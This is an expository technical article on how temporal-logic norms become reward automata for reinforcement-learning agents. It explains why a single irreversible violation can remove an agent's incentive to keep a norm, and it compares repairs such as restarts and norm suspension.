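# Why a learning agent can stop obeying its norms after one irreversible violation, and how the specification can be repaired

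## How a norm becomes an automaton and then a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to make their total as large as it can. This works well when a designer can express the whole aim in numbers, but less well when the agent must also respect norms, which are rules about how one ought to behave, such as laws, safety rules and manners. People expect an agent that has broken a norm to follow it afterwards, just as a driver who has run one red light must still stop at the next.

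One way to train an agent to follow norms is to write each norm as a formula of temporal logic (a logic for statements about what happens over time), translate the formula into a small finite-state machine, and compute part of the reward from the machine's state. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) calls its version a restraining bolt, after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. In this version, the agent and the authority that imposes the rules each extract their own set of features from the world. For many everyday norms, however, a single breach moves the machine into a state it can never leave, and from then on the reward gives the agent no reason to keep the norm.

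### The robot and its world

A hospital delivery robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the far wing several times a shift. The short route goes through a ward and takes three steps, while the route around the ward takes six. During quiet hours, from 22:00 to 06:00, the robot must never cross the ward.

The usual model for such a problem is the labelled Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here, where the robot is, the time, and what it carries), the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability Pr(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a labelling function L that lists the facts true in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The ward rule depends on two facts, *ward* and *quiet*. L lists both when the robot is inside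 the ward at 23:00 and neither when it is in the corridor at noon.

Labels can cover actions as well as places. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, added the chosen action to the label because many norms forbid an action whatever state it leads to. Someone also has to supply the labels. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, concede that having labels available is a strong assumption for many real-world problems, and suggest that a separate technique such as object detection could provide them.

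A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. We compare policies by their discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent that has learned the Q-values of the best policy only needs to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

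Suppose a delivery earns 10 on arrival and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Counting only this delivery, the route from the pharmacy through the ward is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, and the route around the ward is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9. A robot with only its task reward therefore crosses the ward at any hour.

### From a sentence to two states

Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" and adds operators for time:

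- ○φ: φ is true at the next step.
- □φ: φ is always true, from now on.
- ◇φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ comes true at some step, and φ holds at every step before it.
- φ R ψ ("release"): ψ holds up to and including the step at which φ comes true, and for good if φ never does.

LTL formulas describe infinite sequences of labels, called traces. LTLf has the same operators but describes finite traces, which suits a robot whose shift ends. In either logic, the ward rule is written as □(quiet → ¬ward), which means that during quiet hours the robot is never in the ward.

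The machine for this formula is small enough to build by hand. After each step, we work out what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. "Always φ" is equivalent to "φ now, and always φ from the next step on". If the robot is in the corridor, or in the ward at noon, φ holds now, so the original formula remains to be satisfied and the machine stays in the same state. If the robot is in the ward at 23:00, φ fails now, so the whole conjunction is false whatever the robot does later. The remaining formula is then "false", and it stays "false" after every later step. The machine needs only two states because these are the only two formulas that can remain.

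| Facts true at this step | Next state, from "kept" | Next state, from "broken" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | kept | broken |
| quiet only | kept | broken |
| ward only | kept | broken |
| quiet and ward | broken | broken |

The norm automaton starts in "kept", its accepting state. A finite trace satisfies the formula exactly when its run ends there. "Broken" is a rejecting sink, so once the automaton enters it, it cannot leave and the norm can never again count as kept. For infinite traces, *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) uses a Rabin automaton, in which acceptance depends on the states that the run visits infinitely often. A run that enters a rejecting sink is permanently rejected in that case too.

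Software translates longer formulas into automata. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. However, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, notes that this growth comes from the number and nesting of the temporal operators, and that the automata for many, if not most, norms stay manageable.

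Neufeld and colleagues hold that no LTL formula faithfully expresses an obligation; a formula can only state the condition under which the agent has complied. They call such a formula a compliance specification. One example is □(quiet → ¬ward), which contains nothing that means "ought". It is true of a robot that takes the long way round every night, and also of one that spends every night in its charging bay, since the norm never came into play.

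Negating the norm's formula gives the violation specification, which becomes true when the agent breaks the norm. In this example, ¬□(quiet → ¬ward) is equivalent to ◇(quiet ∧ ward), which means that at some point the robot is in the ward during quiet hours. The automaton for the negation has the same two states and transitions as the original, but the accepting state is now "broken", which was the rejecting sink, instead of "kept".

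### The reward and the product state

The reward now has two parts. At each step the agent receives its task reward, plus a fixed amount rᵢ for every norm i whose automaton has just moved into, or stayed in, an accepting state:

R′ = R(s, a) + Σ rᵢ, summed over the norms whose automata are accepting after the step.

The rᵢ are bonuses when the specifications describe compliance and penalties when they describe violations. Neufeld and colleagues chose penalties because an agent would receive a compliance bonus even at noon, when the ward rule requires nothing, and could collect more of it by prolonging its run.

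On the short way, the robot enters the ward at its second step and delivers at its third. If the run ends with that delivery and every step the ward automaton spends in "broken" carries a penalty of 2, crossing at night is worth 8.1 − 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 4.68. The way round is still worth 5.9, so it is the better route, as it would be with any penalty above about 1.28. The penalty applies at the third step even though the robot has already left the ward, because in the sink the norm's share of the reward is the same whatever the robot does.

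For this to work, the agent must know the state of the automaton. Suppose a different rule requires a robot that has visited the isolation room to stay out of every ward until it has been disinfected. Two robots stand on the same square of the corridor at the same time, one fresh from isolation and the other from the kitchen. Only the first would break the rule by entering a ward, but a policy that considers only the square and the time must send both the same way. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, makes the general point that when reward depends on history, the best policy may not be memoryless.

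The remedy is to run the automaton alongside the environment and define the policy on product states, which are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. When the robot acts, the next s is still random, the labels determine the next q, and the reward depends only on the product state, the action and its result. Standard learning methods apply again because q holds all the history that the reward depends on. An optimal policy for this enlarged MDP corresponds to an optimal policy for the original problem with its history-dependent reward. Neufeld and colleagues take this result from earlier work and extend it to labels that include actions.

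Each norm multiplies the number of states in the problem by the number of states in its automaton, so ten norms with two-state automata make the problem up to 1,024 times larger. Unless the environment is small, that is too large for a method that stores Q in a table with one entry per state and action, but it is manageable with a neural network. When Neufeld and colleagues trained agents to play Pac-Man under norms, they gave the network 83 features of the game and a row of zeros and ones marking the current state of each automaton.

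### Three kinds of obligation

The ward rule applies at a single moment. If it is quiet hours now, the agent must stay out now. Other norms extend over time. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes duties to keep something true until a deadline from duties to bring something about before one. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of obligation. The agent must fulfil a punctual obligation as soon as something triggers it, uphold a maintenance obligation continuously until a deadline, and satisfy the condition of an achievement obligation at least once before a deadline.

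| Kind | Everyday example | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Stop when the light is red | □(red → stop) | ◇(red ∧ ¬stop) |
| Maintenance | Keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening the account | □(open → (day30 R positive)) | ◇(open ∧ (¬day30 U ¬positive)) |
| Achievement | Pay within 30 days of receiving the invoice | □(invoice → (pay R ¬overdue)) | ◇(invoice ∧ (¬pay U overdue)) |

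In each row, the last formula is the negation of the one before it. The ward rule is a punctual obligation, since a prohibition is an obligation not to do something, and the isolation rule is a maintenance obligation with disinfection as its deadline. In the achievement row, *overdue* becomes true on day 31, and a customer who pays on that day has broken the norm, because the formula requires payment strictly before the deadline. If the trace stops on day 20 with the invoice unpaid, the customer has complied, because the deadline never came.

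All three compliance automata have a rejecting sink, which suits some norms better than others. Governatori and colleagues ask what happens to a duty after its deadline passes. The duty to deliver a wedding cake lapses once the party is over, because the cake is then of no use, so the sink represents this case fairly well. It represents an unpaid invoice poorly, because the invoice must still be paid after the deadline. The automaton enters the sink on day 31 and stays there even if the debtor pays on day 32, although that payment matters a good deal to the creditor.

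### What "irrecoverable" can mean

Once an automaton enters its rejecting sink, no continuation of the trace can satisfy the formula. This follows only from the formula and the trace so far, not from any facts about hospitals or robots. Camacho and colleagues describe the formulas for which this happens as safe, meaning that they assert that a bad prefix never occurs. A bad prefix is a beginning of a trace that no continuation can make satisfy the formula. For the ward rule, every trace that contains a step with both *quiet* and *ward* has a bad prefix.

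A robot can also lose all chance of keeping a norm when the automaton is not in a sink. Kasenberg and Scheutz simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot with a limited battery. When the battery is empty, the only action left is *beDead*, which does nothing, so the robot cannot even reach its dock. Their cleaning norm requires clean rooms at every step, so the first mess violates it permanently. A milder norm would require only that a dirty room eventually be clean again, □(dirty → ◇clean). If a room is dirty and the battery is dead, the automaton for this milder norm is in a state it would leave as soon as the room was clean, but the robot can no longer clean it. This product state is a dead end only in this environment, and would not be one if a passer-by could plug the robot in. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planning algorithm identifies the product states from which no accepting behaviour is reachable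 and steers the robot away from them.

Whether damage is lasting depends only on the world, not on what norms anyone has written. The vacuum robot has a stock of "health" that drops when it sucks up something harmful and that nothing restores, and a person who walks into a room with broken glass may get hurt. No later action undoes either harm. If no formula mentions the robot's health, every automaton can stay in a live state while that health runs out.

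These conditions can occur together. A robot that injures a patient while breaking a rule against injury causes lasting damage and also puts the automaton in its sink. But under an "always" norm, a violation puts the automaton in its sink even if it causes no lasting damage. Suppose the delivery robot rolls one step into the ward at 22:01 and rolls out again without waking anyone. The battery is charged, the way round is open, and the robot can do everything it could do a minute earlier, including staying out of the ward. The automaton for □(quiet → ¬ward) is still in its rejecting sink, with almost eight hours of quiet left.

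## All-or-nothing objectives and their silence after failure, from 2011

The robot's behaviour over the remaining eight hours depends on the objective its designers chose. The simplest objective is to maximise the probability that the formula holds over the whole run. Each run then counts only as satisfying or violating the formula, so a night with one step inside the ward scores the same as a night spent driving back and forth through it.

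### The probability of a perfect record

In *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) showed how to compute the best policy for this objective, for any LTL formula. Their robot moves between places on a graph. Its motion is unreliable, and it can observe conditions at a place, such as whether a road is congested, only when it arrives, but the designer knows all the probabilities.

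The method first forms the product of the robot's MDP with a Rabin automaton for the formula. It then finds the accepting end components, which are groups of product states where the robot can stay for ever and satisfy the formula by doing so. Let x(p) be the highest probability of reaching such a group from product state p. It is 1 inside the groups and 0 wherever no policy can reach one. Everywhere else,

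x(p) = maxₐ Σ Pr(p, a, p′) x(p′), summed over the next states p′,

and the best action is any a that attains the maximum.

In a rejecting sink, x stays 0 whatever happens next, so every action attains the maximum. Ding and colleagues note in parentheses that where the robot can no longer reach an accepting component, the actions "are irrelevant and can be chosen arbitrarily".

In their example, a surveillance robot collects a task at a station, travels to one of two places to observe a certain event, and returns for the next task once it has seen it. At one of the places the event appears on only 80% of visits, so the robot may have to go there several times. The formula requires the robot to repeat this cycle forever and never to collect a new task before finishing the current one. If a motion error carries the robot back through the station before it has seen the event, the formula becomes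 permanently false, even though the robot could still resume its rounds. Resuming them and parking in a corridor both have zero probability of satisfying the formula, so the method gives no reason to prefer either.

The companion paper *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011) adds a cost for the robot to minimise while it satisfies the formula. The older objective of maximising the probability of satisfying the formula remains in use. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines a reward for learning agents and proves that the policy with the highest expected discounted reward also maximises this probability.

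Kasenberg and Scheutz noticed that the probability of keeping a norm can be zero before the agent has done anything. In their simulation, a person makes a mess with probability 0.2 at each step and the vacuum robot must sometimes recharge, so no policy can keep every room clean for ever. Every policy therefore has zero probability of keeping the cleaning norm, and a robot that cleans all day scores no better than one that never leaves its dock.

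### The same gap in reactive synthesis

Engineers who generate controllers automatically from logical specifications had already encountered a similar problem. Their specifications often have the form A → G, which means that if the environment keeps the assumptions A, the system must keep the guarantees G. If the environment breaks A, the implication is true whatever the system does, so the system "can act arbitrarily from that time on", as Bloem, Greimel and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*.

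Bloem and colleagues give an example in which two clients share a resource. The controller must grant each request at the next step and must never grant both clients at once. The specification assumes that the clients never make requests at the same time. A synthesis program called Lily produced a controller that satisfies this specification. But if both clients make a request at the same time once, and only the second client makes a request at every later step, the controller keeps breaking its guarantees for ever. Bloem and colleagues show another controller for the same specification whose errors never outnumber the clients' errors by more than a fixed amount. Both controllers satisfy the formula A → G (if the assumptions hold, so do the guarantees), so a synthesis program that checks only this formula may return either. Ehlers observes that engineers who build safety-critical systems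 by hand typically ensure that some guarantees still hold when an assumption fails, whereas automatically synthesised systems typically lack this robustness.

In the hospital case, the agent itself breaks the rule and its formula becomes permanently false, whereas here someone else breaks an assumption and the formula becomes permanently true. Either way, nothing the system does afterwards can change the truth value, so an objective that depends only on that value cannot rank the system's later behaviour.

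Bloem and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing verdict with a running total of penalties. Each assumption and each guarantee gets its own automaton, with a penalty on every transition that violates it. After a violation, the automaton either returns to its initial state (a reset) or stays where it was (a skip). The user chooses between these and sets the penalties. The algorithm adds up the penalties for all the guarantees and looks for the controller with the lowest worst-case ratio of system errors to environment errors. If every error has a penalty of 1 and leads to a reset, and some controller makes no errors as long as the environment makes none, the algorithm can find a controller whose errors exceed the environment's by at most a fixed number. It does so in time proportional to the size of the specification. Resets and skips reappear in the work on norms as restarts and suspensions.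 However, the 2009 method has no learning agent and covers only safety properties.

### Why a constant reward cannot guide the agent

A reward does no better than a probability if the norm's reward in the sink is the same at every step, even though the agent keeps receiving it after the breach.

Call the sink ⊥ and let c be the reward the norm contributes at each step there. It may be a penalty, a bonus or zero. The automaton affects neither how the environment responds to actions nor the task reward. Let Q_task(s, a) be the action value for an agent that has never had the norm and follows its best policy. If the discount factor γ is below 1 and the run never ends, then for every environment state s and action a,

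Q((s, ⊥), a) = Q_task(s, a) + c / (1 − γ).

To prove this, take any policy that the agent might follow in the sink. The automaton stays in ⊥, so the policy produces the same sequences of states and actions, with the same probabilities, as it would for an agent without the norm. Along each sequence, the return is

(r₀ + c) + γ(r₁ + c) + γ²(r₂ + c) + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) + c(1 + γ + γ² + …).

The first bracket on the right is the task return, and the second sums to 1/(1 − γ). The norm therefore adds the same amount, c/(1 − γ), to the return of every policy after every first action. The incentive collapse occurs because adding this constant does not change which policy is best, so an agent in the sink has the same best policy as an agent with no norm.

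The size of c doesn't affect this. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 per step lowers every action value by 10,000, so the robot ranks its routes as before.

If there is no task reward either, every action in the sink has the same value, c/(1 − γ), and the agent's choice depends on how the program breaks ties. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, train an agent that receives a positive reward when its automaton reaches an accepting state it still has to visit and zero otherwise. They state that once the automaton enters a non-accepting sink, the probability of satisfying the formula is zero under any policy. Their algorithm also stops the training episode at that point, so the learner never updates the action values of sink states, which keep their arbitrary initial values. An agent that entered such a state after training would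 take the action with the highest initial value. If the initial values were all equal, it might take the first action in the list.

The proof assumes that the run never ends, and the problem can get worse if it does. Suppose the robot that entered the ward at 22:01 is back at the pharmacy with one delivery to make, and the run ends with that delivery. As before, the delivery earns 10, γ is 0.9 per step, and every step in the sink incurs a penalty of 2. The route through the ward is now worth 8.1 − 2 × 2.71 = 2.68. The route around it is worth 5.9 − 2 × 4.69 ≈ −3.5, because the robot collects six penalties instead of three. Without any norm, the ward route would be better by 2.2. The penalty raises that advantage to 6.1, so the robot has more reason to cross the ward than it would without the rule.

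The proof assumes that the automaton is in the sink, stays there, and yields the same norm reward for every action, so a repair has to break one of these conditions. Suspension, in which the agent accepts a penalty to keep the automaton in its current state for one step, keeps it from entering the sink. A restart moves it out after it has entered.

### Four ways to attach the reward

A designer can attach a reward to the two-state ward automaton in several ways. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose each trip counts as one time step, with γ = 0.9 per trip, and the robot keeps making trips during the quiet hours forever. The shortcut through the ward gives 3 more reward per trip than the way round. A robot that takes it on every trip gains a discounted total of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30.

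| Scheme | Gain from always crossing over never crossing | Deters a deliberate first breach if | After the first breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward b on every trip while the norm is kept | 30 − 10b | b > 3 | crossing is better by 3 per trip |
| One penalty P on entering the sink | 30 − P | P > 30 | crossing is better by 3 per trip |
| Penalty p on every trip in the sink | 30 − 10p | p > 3 | crossing is better by 3 per trip |
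| The episode ends at the breach | 3 − 9w, where w is the worth of a trip the long way round | w > 1/3 | the agent has no further rewards to compare |
| For comparison: price p per breach, then a restart | 30 − 10p | p > 3 | crossing is worse by p − 3 per trip |

A single penalty is easy to set too low, although it looks like the most natural choice because it resembles a fine. A penalty of 20 is almost seven times what the robot gains from one crossing, but the robot incurs it only once and can then cross forever, which leaves it 10 ahead. Spread over all future trips at this discount, a single penalty of 20 equals 2 per trip, while the shortcut gains 3. The required penalty also grows with the agent's foresight. It must exceed 300 with γ = 0.99 and 3,000 with γ = 0.999. Under a restart, a penalty of 4 per breach is enough for all three discount factors, because the robot incurs it again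 for every crossing.

A penalty on every trip in the sink and a penalty for each crossing followed by a restart have the same threshold, and a robot that crosses on every trip incurs the same total under both. The schemes differ only for a robot that has crossed once and could go back to the long way. Going back avoids the penalty p on every later trip under the restart scheme, but under the recurring penalty the robot incurs p whichever way it goes.

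Neufeld and colleagues prefer penalties to compliance bonuses because bonuses led to prolonged runs in their own experiments. Their example is a merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market, under a norm against taking wood from trees, and who receives a reward r for each step without a violation. They calculate that, at γ = 0.9, r must exceed 103.1 for obeying to be better than taking the wood, but must stay below 60.0 for finishing the journey to be better than lingering among bandits, so no value of r meets both conditions.

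The first of these figures is too high for the automaton they describe. Their sum deducts r only at the step where the merchant takes the wood, but the compliance automaton stays in its sink from then on, so the merchant also loses r at each of the five remaining steps. Including those losses lowers the threshold to 103.1 / 4.69 ≈ 22, and any r between 22 and 60 makes obeying the best of the three policies they compare. In this small example, a designer can therefore avoid the incentive to linger by tuning the reward. Tuning does not help once the merchant has taken wood, because every action then earns zero reward.

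Ending the episode deters a breach because the agent loses everything it would have earned later. This works well if later trips are worth a lot. But if a trip uses energy worth more than the delivery earns, w is negative, and the robot does best to enter the ward at once to end the episode. In a real hospital, the night continues after the breach, and the robot must act in states it never trained in.

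### Why an accident is enough

A large enough penalty deters deliberate breaches, but robots also break rules by accident, so even a careful designer has to consider the sink. Suppose that on 5% of trips a wheel slips or a door sensor fails and the robot ends up in the ward against its policy, with the usual gain of 3. The thresholds in the table do not change. The probability that the robot gets through 100 trips without an accident is 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%, so the norm stops binding within 100 trips with probability about 99.4%. That probability passes 50% on the fourteenth trip.

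After its first accident, a robot under any of the three schemes that keep it running takes the shortcut on purpose. On average, it avoids the ward on about 19 of its 100 trips and goes through it on the other 81. Raising the single penalty from 31 to 31,000 does not change this average. With a restart and a penalty of 4, the robot enters the ward only by accident, about 5 times.

Hasanbeig and colleagues measured how much a safeguard can reduce violations. Their agent estimates the risk that an action will lead to a violation within the next few steps and refuses actions whose risk is too high. On a slippery grid, where 15% of moves go in a random direction, 36.5% of training episodes ended in an unsafe state without this safeguard and none did with it. In Pac-Man, the safeguard reduced the share from 52.7% to 10.8%. But an agent that fails in one episode out of nine still needs an incentive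 to behave well afterward.

Another idea is to hide the automaton's state from the agent. A robot that cannot tell "kept" from "broken" has to act the same way in both. With the 5% accident rate and a single penalty P, a robot that always aims to obey gains 1.5 on average from accidental shortcuts and loses about 0.345P, while a robot that always crosses gets 30 − P. Always aiming to obey is therefore the better fixed habit if P exceeds about 43.5, and the robot keeps it after an accident. This works for the ward rule, which depends only on the present moment, but it would not work for the isolation rule, because the robot has to know whether it has been in the isolation room. Hiding the state also means that the reward no longer depends only on what the agent can observe now, the property that made standard learning methods applicable.

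### One formula for all norms, or one automaton each

Suppose the hospital has a second rule that the robot stops whenever a patient is in its path, □(patient → stop). The designer can join both rules in one formula, □(quiet → ¬ward) ∧ □(patient → stop), and build one automaton, or build a separate automaton for each rule.

The joint formula becomes false as soon as either rule is broken. After one step into the ward at 22:01, the joint automaton is in its sink, and by the result above the robot's best policy is the same as if it had no norms. The robot no longer has a reason to stop for patients, even though it has never broken that rule.

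With separate automata, the collapse affects only the norm that the robot broke. The proof is the same as before, except that the rewards of the norms still in force count as part of the task. The ward rule again adds the same constant to every option, so the best policy is the one for a robot that only has to make its deliveries and follow the patient rule.

The difference grows with the number of norms. If a robot has ten norms and breaks each by accident on 1% of trips, independently of the others, a joint formula fails after about ten trips on average, and then none of the norms is in force. With separate automata, each norm stays in force for 100 trips on average.

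Joining norms can even leave one of them without effect before any violation. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that a robot that enters the ward during quiet hours must drive slowly, □((quiet ∧ ward) → slow). Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when the agent has broken another norm. Every trace that satisfies the ward rule also satisfies this one, since *quiet* and *ward* never occur together in it. The conjunction of the two is therefore logically equivalent to the ward rule alone, and the duty to drive slowly adds nothing. If that duty has its own automaton, the automaton is still in "kept" when the robot enters the ward, so a penalty for driving fast can still influence the robot.

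In Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot example, no policy can keep the cleaning norm. If the designer joins it with a norm against letting people come to harm, the probability of satisfying both is zero from the start. A robot that leaves broken glass where someone will step on it then scores the same as one that removes it. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead give each norm its own automaton and weight. Neufeld and colleagues argue that methods that maximise the probability of satisfying a formula cannot handle norms, and that the restraining bolt suits norms because it rewards each specification individually.

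Giving each norm its own automaton is not enough if their rewards are still tied together. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) tracks the state of each norm individually, but suggests that the reward function could set all future rewards to zero after a violation. With a fixed reward for each norm, an agent might break one norm and still collect the rewards for all the others, and this change would prevent that. But if all later rewards are zero whatever the agent does, they give it no reason to obey the remaining norms, just as with a joint formula.

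Joining norms also reduces computation. Ten rules of the form "always φ", where φ concerns only the present step, need two automaton states when joined and up to 1,024 combinations of states when separate. The joint automaton is smaller because it merges every combination with at least one broken rule into a single state, which does not record which rules are still intact. Separate automata keep that record, so after its slip at 22:01 the delivery robot still stops for every patient it meets. However, it now crosses the ward, where it meets them, on every trip until morning.

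## Paying to skip a step, 2013 to 2018

Drivers sometimes have to break a traffic rule to keep moving. In Singapore, a driver should leave a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle and must not cross a solid double white line. *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues, 2020) points out that an autonomous vehicle that comes up behind a badly parked car on such a road may have to break one of these rules. A planner that accepts only routes satisfying every rule then finds no route. A sensible driver breaks the less important rule, for as short a time as possible.

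In 2013 roboticists began to publish planners whose automata can skip a step of the trace for a penalty. The planner looks for the route with the lowest total penalty. Kasenberg and Scheutz later used skipping to keep a norm in force after a violation.

### Ranking routes by what they skip

Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, gave an algorithm for robots that move on a fixed graph. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extended it to vehicles that move continuously. They measure how badly a route breaks a rule by its "level of unsafety". To find it, we take the sequence of labels that the route produces and erase steps until the rest satisfies the rule. Each erased step costs the rule's weight times the step's duration, and the level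 of unsafety is the cost of the cheapest set of steps that will do:

level of unsafety = min over I of Σ (weight × duration of step i), summed over the steps i in I,

where I ranges over the sets of steps whose removal leaves a trace that satisfies the rule.

For the ward rule □(quiet → ¬ward), the steps to erase are those the agent spends in the ward during quiet hours. If every step lasts one minute, a night with one such step has a level equal to the rule's weight, and a night with fifty has a level fifty times as high. An all-or-nothing objective gives both nights the same score.

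Not every planner of this kind makes that distinction. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) assign each formula a reward, which the robot earns only if its whole run satisfies the formula. The planner gives up the least valuable formulas and keeps the rest. But a robot that has to enter the ward once loses the entire reward for the ward rule, and fifty more visits bring no further loss under that rule. In her doctoral thesis, *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning*, Tůmová (2013) uses such rewards for long-term missions, but for safety rules she penalizes each step that leads to a violation.

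A route of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of steps to erase, so a planner cannot try them all. Reyes Castro and colleagues instead add transitions to each rule's automaton. The original transitions have zero weight, and the new ones have the rule's weight. In their driving experiments, each rule's automaton has a single state, so a new transition is a loop. When a step breaks the rule, the automaton stays in that state and the step adds the rule's weight to the route's total. The lowest total weight of an accepting run then equals the level of unsafety, and a shortest-path search on the product of the road map and the automata finds the best route.

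The experiments divided the rules into three ranked classes. The first was to stay off the pavement, and the second was not to cross a solid centre line. The third contained two rules, not to drive in the wrong direction (weight 1) and not to cross a dotted centre line (weight 10). The planner compares two routes on the first class and moves to the next only if they tie, so it will not accept any extra time on the pavement to reduce wrong-way driving. On a simulated street with two obstacles in the right-hand lane, the planner at first returned the car to its lane between the obstacles. After Reyes Castro and colleagues added the dotted-line rule, that route scored 87.4, worse than the 84.1 for staying in the wrong lane past both obstacles, so the car stayed there. In Singapore, they also ran the planner on a golf cart, which drove round a stalled car through the oncoming lane and then returned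 to its own.

Measuring unsafety by the steps erased gives odd results for rules about the change from one step to the next. Suppose a car must stay in its lane, changes lane once after ten minutes, and arrives one minute later. Erasing either the first ten minutes or the last minute removes the change from the trace. The shorter erasure sets the level of unsafety, which is one minute times the weight. If the car had arrived five minutes after the change, the level would have been five times as high for the same manoeuvre. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues therefore add 1 for each forbidden transition, regardless of the time before or after it. Reyes Castro and colleagues had already departed from their own definition in their experiments, where a lane change adds the same amount however long it takes.

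*This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, by Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, uses a different kind of skip, called weighted skipping. The automaton can move as if some facts were different, at a cost that depends on which facts are changed. In the paper's example, a robot must stay off the carpets until it reaches a pair of slippers, but every path to the slippers crosses a carpet. The user sets a cost of 1 for changing the value of *carpet* and 10 for changing the value of *slippers*. The robot can cross one carpet while the automaton moves as if the floor were bare, or stay where it is while the automaton moves as if the robot had reached the slippers. It crosses the carpet because that has the lower cost.

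A planner can use such a substitution to waive a goal that the robot cannot reach. Holding the automaton in place does not waive the goal, because an automaton that cannot leave a non-accepting state without the slippers will still be in that state at the end.

All these planners assume that each action has only one possible result. In *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska extend the substitution method to actions with random results. In their example, a robot carries a tray of dishes to the kitchen and should avoid the bedroom. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks the dishes, while the route through the bedroom always succeeds but has a violation cost of 1. The method computes the best trade-offs between the probability of success and the expected violation cost, and the user picks one. It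 covers only formulas that a finite trace can satisfy, such as "reach the kitchen", so it cannot handle a norm that must hold forever.

### Keep or suspend

Kasenberg and Scheutz wanted a method for norms that apply forever in a world with chance events. The method had to rank policies even when every policy had zero probability of perfect compliance, so they let the agent suspend a norm for one step and incur a penalty.

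At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and, for each norm, either "keep" or "suspend". If it chooses "keep", the norm's automaton moves as usual at no cost. If it chooses "suspend", the automaton stays in its current state and the agent incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight w. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the result a conflict resolution automaton. It has the same states as the original norm automaton, and only the transitions and their costs are new. For the ward rule, the transitions from "kept" are:

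| Facts true at this step | If the agent keeps the norm | If it suspends the norm |
|---|---|---|
| quiet and ward | broken, cost 0 | kept, cost w |
| anything else | kept, cost 0 | kept, cost w |

From "broken", both choices lead back to "broken", so the agent has to suspend the norm on the very step of the breach.

The violation cost of a run is the discounted sum

Viol = W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + …,

where Wₜ is the total weight of the norms that the agent suspends at step t.

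Keeping a norm adds no penalty, even on the step that sends its automaton into the sink, so the penalties alone give the agent no reason to suspend a norm. But every norm's automaton must also accept the run, and no automaton accepts a run that enters its sink. A robot that enters the ward must therefore suspend the ward rule, incurring the penalty w on entry and again for every further step there. After its slip at 22:01, the delivery robot has the same reason to stay out of the ward as it had at 22:00. The proof of the incentive collapse does not apply, because the automaton never reaches the sink.

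### Computing the policy

Like Ding and colleagues' method, the algorithm looks for accepting end components, which are groups of product states where the agent can satisfy the formulas by staying forever. When norms can be suspended, such groups can exist even for norms that no policy could keep perfectly.

Within each group, the algorithm finds the lowest expected violation cost by value iteration. It begins with a guess V(p) for every product state p and repeatedly replaces it with

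V(p) ← minₐ Σ Pr(p, a, p′) [W(p, a, p′) + γV(p′)], summed over the next states p′,

until the values settle. Here a includes the choices to keep or suspend, and W is the total weight of the norms suspended.

The actions with the lowest violation cost do not always produce an accepting run. Suppose a norm requires the robot to return to the pharmacy repeatedly, □◇pharmacy. Staying away for one more step adds no violation cost, since the robot can always go later, so a robot that considers only this cost may put off the visit forever. Kasenberg and Scheutz's first solution is to make the agent take a random permitted action with a small probability ε, so that it visits every state of the group infinitely often. In practice, they found it better to keep only the lowest-cost actions and search again for accepting end components in what remains. This was enough in every domain they tested.

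A second round of value iteration covers the states outside these groups. The algorithm never updates states that cannot reach any accepting group, so they keep the value Σwᵢ/(1 − γ), the penalty for suspending every norm forever. The agent avoids these states because their value is high.

The output is the set of actions with the lowest violation penalty in each product state, and a separate algorithm can choose among these to pursue the agent's task. Norms therefore have strict priority over the task. A delivery robot built this way would take the longer route at night no matter how small the ward rule's weight, because no gain in delivery time can offset a violation penalty. A restraining bolt adds the task reward and the penalty together, so a large enough gain outweighs the penalty.

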